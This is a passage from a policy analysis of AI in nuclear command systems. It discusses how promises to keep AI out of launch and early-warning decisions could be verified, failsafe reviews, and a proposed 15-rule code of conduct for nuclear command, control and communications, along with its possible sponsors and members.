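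Descriptions of current practice are no clearer. The commander of American nuclear forces called AI "now integral" to his command's mission. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on uses such as protecting command networks from hackers. Both statements may be true, but a Chinese analyst could learn very little from them about what the software does.

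Governments could also exchange the standards they use to test software, such as how many simulated false alarms a program must handle and who may approve it. This would show each side how seriously the other takes the problem, and engineers could borrow better methods. It would not show that anyone had run the tests. Sharing test results would be more convincing, but it could also reveal which false signals fool a warning system, and an adversary could use them.

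### Failsafe reviews

A failsafe review is a country's own examination of its safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. By 1958, the US Air Force used the term "fail safe" for a procedure in which bombers could take off on an alert but would not continue to their targets without a further order. Other safeguards include codes that unlock a weapon and the rule that nobody can launch one alone.

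*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission completed the first between 1990 and 1992. Little about it is public, but it appears to have led the US Navy to add coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022. According to NTI, it covered nuclear weapons, the command system, and the systems that warn of and assess an attack.

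The second review ended in 2024, and NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress received a briefing on it. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not been briefed. The briefing may have taken place after that, but if a European specialist could not tell whether it had happened, other governments probably know little about what the reviewers found.

These reviews avoid the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the government doesn't have to reveal secrets to other countries. Reviewers with security clearances can read code that foreign inspectors would not be allowed to see, and they can recommend repairs. A government can also start a review without negotiating with other countries. But a rival learns only that a review took place, and has to trust that the reviewers were independent and that someone acted on their findings.

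A government can reveal somewhat more, as France does. The French defence code describes how the country separates the people who keep its nuclear weapons secure from those who would carry out an order to use them, and officials report to parliament on these controls. Berghofer contrasts this with Britain, where a secretive group audits the nuclear deterrent for weaknesses and parliament has hardly discussed the subject. Kimball proposes going further, with independent audits and regular military reports on the AI tools used in nuclear operations.

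NTI and its partners have promoted failsafe reviews at workshops with experts and officials from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. In February the European Leadership Network (2026) joined other policy networks in calling on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews that take account of AI. The American review ended in 2024, so it may already be out of date on AI.

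### Exercises, spies and insiders

The 1986 Stockholm document gave European states the right to send observers to one another's large military exercises. If states extended this right to nuclear command exercises, foreign officers could watch a crew receive, check and act on an order, and see whether anyone had time to question it. But the hosts would choose what to show, and might run the exercise by hand even if they planned to use software in a war. The observers could also time every step, which would help an attacker.

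Intelligence services can look for contracts, job advertisements and engineers who talk about their work. To examine the software itself, they would probably have to break into the command network, which could look like the start of an attack. They can also be wrong. American intelligence missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2002 it wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. It made the second mistake largely because it knew Iraq was good at hiding things and so did not expect to find direct evidence. A government that suspects its rival of hiding AI could easily reason the same way.

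A whistleblower could reveal what satellites and inspectors cannot, because somebody has to write and install the software. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. But governments cannot count on such defections, and insiders take great risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An insider can also lie, and another government may have no way to check the story.

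### Checking chips and models

Most technical proposals are for agreements on the largest AI models, which need data centres full of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking what known data centres do and making sure nobody has hidden others. It describes six layers of checks. Some use security features inside the chips to log their activity, others attach monitoring devices outside the chips, and others rely on data-centre staff. Engineers could retrofit some of the outside devices to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

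These proposals would work poorly for a nuclear command system. A program that classifies radar tracks might run on a few ordinary computers, so an inspector counting advanced chips would miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also advises building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitors can enter them with less risk of exposing secrets, but this is impossible if the agreement covers the sensitive site itself. According to the same paper, it is also difficult to verify claims about every use of a model, because monitors would first have to know about every copy.

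A secure chip could in principle confirm that a launch computer was running the same program as last year, without revealing the program. This would detect a secret replacement, but it could not show what the program did or whether there was a second computer in the next room. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally, but they want researchers to test this hypothesis, and small warning programs may be an exception.

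Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. Using AI to search computer logs for violations could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. The country would then hand over less data, its rival would have more doubts and ask for more access, and the fear of spying would grow. Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what they disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

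Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, and better measurement can't settle that question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political positions rather than seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

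### Little to gain from automating launch

A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if cheating brings little gain. Coe and Vaynman give a condition for an agreement without inspections, which can be written as:

d[w + q(1 − w)]B ≥ dwG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret programme costs k, works with probability w in each round, and brings a gain of G if it works. On the left, B is the total benefit of the agreement to both parties, which the cheat can lose if it is caught or if the new weapon works and so exposes the programme. As in the earlier model, q is the chance of detection and d is the weight a government puts on the next round.

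Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 0.9, w is 0.2, B is 2 and k is 0.1. If G is 1, the temptation is 0.08 and the left side is 0.36 even with no chance of detection, so the promise holds. If G is 5, the temptation rises to 0.8, and the other side needs a 31% chance of detecting the programme in each round for the promise to hold. The same weak monitoring might therefore be enough for one AI promise and not for another.

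Automating launch seems to belong to the first case. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that it could make a nuclear threat more effective. But the enemy would have to know about it, so a government that wanted this advantage would have to break its promise openly. Secret automation could still ensure retaliation after an attack killed the leaders, but governments can prepare for that in other ways, such as authorizing officers in advance to retaliate. A malfunction could also start a war that destroyed the country that cheated, and this danger adds greatly to k.

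In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which reportedly allowed a small crew in a bunker to order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. The public learned of it only in 1993, so a state can hide such a system for years. But the Soviet government apparently kept people involved in the decision to launch, even though it feared a surprise attack on its leaders.

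AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision, so leaders will not hand the decision to a machine. This is probably right about most governments, though less certain for North Korea. Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state would never want to cheat, because such a state would need no agreement. Most governments probably would not automate launch anyway, which makes a promise not to do so easy to trust but also means that it changes little.

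### The fear of falling behind in early warning

A promise to keep AI out of early warning would be much harder to trust, because a government that broke it might gain minutes to decide or to move forces out of danger. Su and colleagues note that governments fear missing a fast or stealthy strike as well as reacting to a false alarm, and that this fear may push them to adopt AI faster. A government that kept the promise would also have to assume, without being able to check, that its rivals were keeping theirs.

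Coe and Vaynman probably understate the difficulty, because their condition assumes that a secret weapon becomes visible once it works, whereas better warning software could run for decades without outsiders noticing. Officials might not even think of it as cheating. Agahi writes that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. An engineer could therefore install it to prevent a false alarm and call it a routine upgrade.

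Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how others use technologies like AI, rather than the technologies themselves. But others can then respond only after the damage is done. This approach is useless for automated launch, because the first visible sign might be a nuclear strike. It is more practical for early warning, because a false alarm may have visible effects before anyone fires, such as bombers taking off or submarines leaving port. A rival that sees them can ask for an explanation.

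## What would a code of conduct for nuclear command systems say?

Crawford, a professor of international law at the University of Sydney, wrote the fullest draft of a code for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). She published it in 2025 and updated it in March 2026. *A Code of Conduct for Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (Crawford, 2027) expands the draft into a book.

The draft has 15 rules, each with a commentary. Rules 1 to 6 restate legal obligations, and Rules 7 to 15 recommend practices that no law requires. Some rules would require almost no change from a government, while others would change who can order a nuclear strike or which targets its forces may attack.

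| Rule | Status | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law | Not threaten or use nuclear force in breach of the UN Charter |
| 2 | Law | Follow the law of armed conflict and any other treaties that bind them |
| 3 | Law | Distinguish civilians from military targets, and avoid indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks |
| 4 | Law | Train nuclear personnel in the law of armed conflict |
| 5 | Law | Teach operators their duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders |
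| 6 | Law | Respect neutral states |
| 7 | Practice | Set up an accountable command authority and require two people for every launch decision |
| 8 | Practice | Keep nuclear weapons away from command posts and warning sites |
| 9 | Practice | Give NC3 its own communications, separate from those of conventional forces |
| 10 | Practice | Set up a secure, open-source hotline with other nuclear-armed states |
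| 11 | Practice | Not attack a nuclear-armed state's high command or interfere with its satellites and other technical means |
| 12 | Practice | Not target NC3 in reprisals or countermeasures |
| 13 | Practice | Not share essential NC3 technology more widely than necessary |
| 14 | Practice | Keep humans on the decision chain and never leave a launch decision to AI |
| 15 | Practice | Create a body to monitor compliance |

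The first six rules create no new duties, but following them would still take work. They draw heavily on *Implications of International Law for Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, in which Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021) want governments to write the law into orders, training and targeting procedures instead of leaving it in a legal annex. Crawford also wants legal advisers involved at every stage that leads to a launch. The advisers would have hardly any time to give advice during a missile's flight, so they would have to do most of their work on plans prepared in advance.

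Nuclear-armed states also disagree about some of this law. When Britain and France joined a 1977 protocol on protecting civilians and the environment, they declared that its new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. They could probably accept Crawford's one-sentence rules but would object to parts of the commentary.

### Two people for every launch

Crawford writes that most nuclear-armed states seem to have adopted the two-person rule. This is probably true of the crews who handle the weapons, but it is not true of leaders. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and the French president and the British prime minister are thought to have the same power. North Korean law gives sole command to Kim Jong Un.

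India and Pakistan come closer to the rule. Su and colleagues note that only the political council of India's Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, and Crawford cites Pakistan as a country where leaders decide jointly. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly each have a nuclear briefcase, but outsiders do not know whether more than one of them must agree. They know even less about China and Israel.

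The draft does not make clear whether Rule 7 applies to heads of government. The rule covers "all launch decisions", but the commentary refers to "delegated persons" and a launcher who "went rogue". A government whose leader has sole authority to launch could therefore accept the rule but apply it only to its crews.

If the rule applied to leaders, the United States would probably need new legislation, and a president might argue that it violated the constitutional powers of the commander-in-chief. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology that access to "the nuclear codes" became a theme of the 2016 presidential election and has shaped the American debate since. A code that other countries also accepted might make the debate less about any one president.

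The military objection is that an enemy could block retaliation by killing either of the two leaders. But a government could reduce this danger by letting any two of three leaders approve a strike. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of leaving each leader unreachable, and each would wrongly approve a strike in 10% of false alarms.

| Who must agree | Chance that a legitimate order gets through | Chance of a mistaken order in a false alarm |
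|---|---|---|
| One leader | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two leaders | 81% | 1% |
| Any two of three leaders | 97% | 3% |

With these invented numbers, the two-of-three rule is better than sole authority on both counts. The calculation assumes that the leaders are in different places and make mistakes independently, but three leaders reading the same faulty warning might all approve the strike.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg add another check at the other end of the chain of command. They argue that a submarine commander who knows that the supreme commander is unstable or reckless must verify that a launch order is lawful, and should refuse it if verification is impossible. They admit that refusing may breach military discipline. This safeguard is also weak, because the commander of a submerged submarine has few ways to check anything, and a second leader in the capital would know much more.

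### Separate communications

Each side in a conventional war tries to cut the other's military communications. Suppose a country jams a satellite to stop enemy tanks from coordinating. If that satellite also carries nuclear orders, the enemy may think a nuclear attack is about to begin. Rule 9 would avoid this by giving nuclear forces their own networks.

The United States does not follow this rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American AEHF satellites provide communications for both nuclear and conventional forces. The Space Force is developing replacements and requested $1.3 billion for them in the 2026 budget. The United States would need new satellites even without Rule 9, but the figure gives some idea of how expensive a second network would be. Poorer nuclear-armed states would find it harder to pay for one. China's Rocket Force operates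 both nuclear and conventional missiles, and outsiders do not know how far the two share communications.

The rule also conflicts with the Pentagon's plan to link nuclear command to a network that connects sensors and commanders across all its forces. Such links would give a nuclear order more routes, making it more likely to get through. Crawford herself lists several simultaneous routes among the requirements for reliable NC3. A workable version of Rule 9 might require a dedicated main network but let governments use any surviving link in an emergency.

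Separate networks would protect NC3 only from an enemy that wanted to avoid hitting it. An enemy planning a nuclear first strike would benefit from knowing which satellites carried nuclear orders.

### A hotline that leaders will answer

Bilateral hotlines generally started as teletype links, gained fax machines in the 1980s and later became secure computer networks, according to *Bilateral Hotlines Worldwide* (2012, updated in 2026). Most existing hotlines are bilateral, but a crisis could involve three or four nuclear-armed states. Connecting all nine nuclear-armed states in pairs would take 36 links.

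For Rule 10, Crawford suggests a shared system such as CATALINK, which the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) proposed as a voluntary addition to existing hotlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes how it would work. A leader would write a text message on a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would route the message, possibly through a dedicated network that uses several kinds of radio signal, and it would arrive within minutes. The designs are public, and each state would build its own equipment with suppliers it trusts, so none would have to rely on a device made by a rival.

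This is one of the least demanding rules in the draft, and following it would reveal almost nothing about a country's nuclear forces. The European Leadership Network says that CATALINK is ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. Switzerland and Germany fund the project, but it needs the support of most nuclear-armed states. In May 2026, its developers were still looking for government backers.

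Better hotline equipment cannot make a government answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Two months later, North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), former Pentagon official David Helvey told a Geneva workshop in February 2026 that hotlines depend on trust and on officials who already have authority to speak.

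Participants at the workshop also played out a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose communications were failing. They increasingly struggled to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some tried social media and public speeches, but these created new doubts about what was genuine. AI adds to such doubts because it can imitate a leader's face and voice. CATALINK could help by using cryptography to show where a message came from, though not whether its contents were true. A code could require each government to name the officials who may answer messages and to exchange regular test messages.

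### Leaving the other side's command alone

Rules 11 and 12 are much more demanding because they would require armed forces to give up targets that they may now attack. In wartime, a command post or military communications centre is normally a lawful target, and Crawford acknowledges that no specific rule of international law forbids attacks on a state's communications.

No nuclear-armed state has publicly accepted such a rule for all NC3. Attacks on these systems, which a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) calls "counter NC3", are an established subject of military planning. States without nuclear weapons would have to change their plans too. South Korea, for example, plans to strike North Korea's leaders if North Korea attacks it with nuclear weapons. Giving up that threat would be a serious loss for a country that has no nuclear weapons.

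Crawford cites existing agreements that protect the satellites and other technical means states use to verify arms control treaties. These agreements are a limited precedent for nuclear command systems. Both sides wanted the satellites to keep working, but in a war each side may want to stop the other's commanders from giving orders.

Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg see a more practical reason for restraint, as they expect the victim of disabling or damaging interference with NC3 to treat it as an armed attack. They advise great caution even in operations that only intrude on such systems. A first agreement could ban peacetime cyber operations that disable or alter nuclear command systems. Armed forces could then keep their wartime plans, although compliance would be hard to check.

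These rules could also do more to keep people in charge than a rule about AI would. A leader who expects to survive the first hour of a war has less reason to automate a response or to give subordinates authority to launch. North Korea's law on automatic retaliation, for example, applies when an attack endangers its command system.

### A narrow rule on AI

Under Rule 14, humans should always be in the decision chain and AI software should not make launch decisions. As far as is known, every nuclear-armed state already complies, so most could accept the rule without changing anything. But North Korea would have to explain who carries out its "automatic" strike, and Russia might have to explain how much its Perimeter system can do without a crew.

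Crawford's stated aim is to avoid false alarms, but having a person make the final decision does not stop software from misreading a sensor. Rule 14 is also narrower than the promise in the Seoul blueprint, which covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed the blueprint, and they could accept Rule 14 and then claim that it had replaced their broader promise. The commentary on Rule 7 advises against using AI as a substitute for either of the two people only "at present", which would allow the substitution later.

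Rule 13 might affect AI more than Crawford intended. Under the rule, software unique to NC3 should not be shared with other systems, because wider use gives attackers more chances to find its weaknesses. The same risk would arise if a military adapted a commercial language model for nuclear planning, since attackers could study the original for years. But a widely used model is not unique to NC3, so it may fall outside the rule. Extending the rule to such models would deprive militaries of the cheapest and often the most capable software.

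In March 2025, Su and colleagues proposed a more exact, two-tier approach to AI. All nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle of human control. They would then identify the systems in which AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each. For example, a limit on warning systems might forbid using the same AI program to interpret both satellite and radar data, so that one could still be checked against the other. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also discusses how to put human control into practice.

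### Is the Hague Code a good precedent?

Crawford argues that support for the Hague Code of Conduct, including from five nuclear-armed states, shows that a code for NC3 is attainable. The comparison works for some of the rules she proposes. A launch notice reveals little that a rival's sensors would not soon detect, and it also benefits the state that sends it. A hotline has similar advantages.

The comparison fails for rules about how a government organises its command. A state would have to reveal some of its best-kept secrets to show that two leaders must approve a strike, or that nuclear orders use separate satellites. Rule 7 would also take power away from the presidents and prime ministers whose approval the code needs, whereas no leader had to give up personal authority to subscribe to the Hague Code.

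The proposed monitoring body also goes beyond the precedent. Crawford compares it to the Missile Technology Control Regime's role in the Hague Code, but the regime's members drafted the code and then handed it over, and Austria, the code's contact point, does not judge compliance. The Hague Code therefore provides no evidence that nuclear-armed states would accept a monitoring body for NC3.

The Montreux Document on private security companies may be a closer model. Like Crawford's draft, it restates existing law and then lists good practices, and the United States, Britain and China all supported it. But it did not require governments to reveal nuclear secrets, so it is a precedent only for the format.

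### How other proposals differ

In October 2025 Su and colleagues set out steps that governments could take separately, starting with those that require little trust. States could say in a UN study which uses of AI worry them most. Governments could agree on principles for testing AI and reviewing it regularly. In classified national rules, they could set stricter standards for the riskiest systems, much as the EU does for civilian AI. Each state could also publish a declaration on AI in its nuclear forces, which the UN Security Council might then endorse.

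Other steps would limit weapons or behaviour. Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform able to carry nuclear weapons, because states could otherwise call a nuclear system conventional. Such a ban would probably affect Russia's self-steering Poseidon torpedo, which Rule 14 would allow if a person ordered its launch. Su and colleagues also propose rules for encounters involving AI-enabled vessels, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, and hotlines for AI incidents, particularly between India and Pakistan.

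| Proposal | Scope | Forum | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford | The whole command system, with one rule mainly about AI | A new code, perhaps sponsored by members of the missile regime | All nuclear-armed states, with a role for others |
| Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg | The law in each state's orders, training and doctrine | None | Each state acts alone |
| Su and colleagues | AI in nuclear forces and in conventional weapons that threaten them | Existing forums | Pairs or small groups first |
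| CATALINK | Messages between leaders | A new communications network | Most and ideally all nuclear-armed states |

Crawford's draft gives diplomats a text to argue about. It also covers dangers unrelated to AI, such as a leader with sole launch authority. But a government could reject the whole code because it objects to one rule. Su and colleagues avoid this by separating the steps, though governments could then take the easy ones and never reach the rest. A short core text with optional parts, similar to the protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, would address both problems.

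### Who could sponsor it?

Crawford suggests that the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime draft the code. They have written one before, and they include the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not members, and a text from a group that restricts exports to some of them would start at a disadvantage. The regime also decides by consensus, so Russia could block the proposal before any non-member saw it.

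Switzerland looks like a better sponsor. It led the talks that produced the Montreux Document, helps fund CATALINK and held a conference on reducing nuclear risks in Geneva in February 2026. It has not joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which may make it more acceptable to nuclear-armed states than Austria, one of that treaty's leading supporters. Switzerland could offer a draft and a meeting place, but it could not make the major powers attend.

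The parties to the ban treaty are less likely to bring nuclear-armed states into talks, because all nine of those states boycotted their conference in December 2026. Melissa Parke, who heads the main campaign for the treaty, said the conference had still influenced them. As evidence, she cited a new British inquiry concerning nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). Both measures deal with harm from past tests, so they provide little evidence that the conference could influence command systems.

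Large UN talks are difficult too. American and Russian opposition weakened the November 2026 agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the broadcaster CNA. Su and colleagues think states could develop ideas at the summits on responsible military AI and through Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an informal American-led initiative involving officials from more than 40 states. In March 2025 they thought a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable, but by October they called it unrealistic because of poor relations between nuclear-armed states.

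### Two states, five or nine?

Two rivals can write rules about the dangers they pose to each other. The United States and China have already published matching statements on human control and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so they could begin by defining what counts as an incident. India and Pakistan need an agreement more because their missiles would take only minutes to arrive. They already notify each other of missile tests, and neither would have to give up sole authority. But other states may refuse terms they didn't help write, and the United States and China would each still have to plan for Russia.

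The P5 include the countries with the largest arsenals, and they have a forum for nuclear questions. Russia has said that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI among themselves first. However, Su and colleagues report that progress in the P5 forum stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that Russia was reluctant to use the forum to negotiate an American proposal on human control. They add that the P5 might fear being at a disadvantage if the other four nuclear-armed states accepted no limits. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the United States, China and Russia promised in Shenzhen could be an easier place to start, although Britain and France would have to join later.

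A shared hotline should ideally include all nine nuclear-armed states, since a crisis may involve any of them. But inviting North Korea could look like recognizing its nuclear status, and Israel could not attend as a nuclear-armed state without ending its policy of silence. A code open to every country would avoid both problems, because a government could sign it without saying whether it had nuclear weapons. It could also include Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, whose aircraft could deliver American nuclear bombs in wartime and which, according to Crawford, have their own NC3 systems.

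Different rules could start with different groups of countries. The United States and China could agree on what human control means for warning software while Switzerland sought wider support for a hotline. A ban on attacking NC3 would need the widest membership, because Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars showed that a country without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear warning system.
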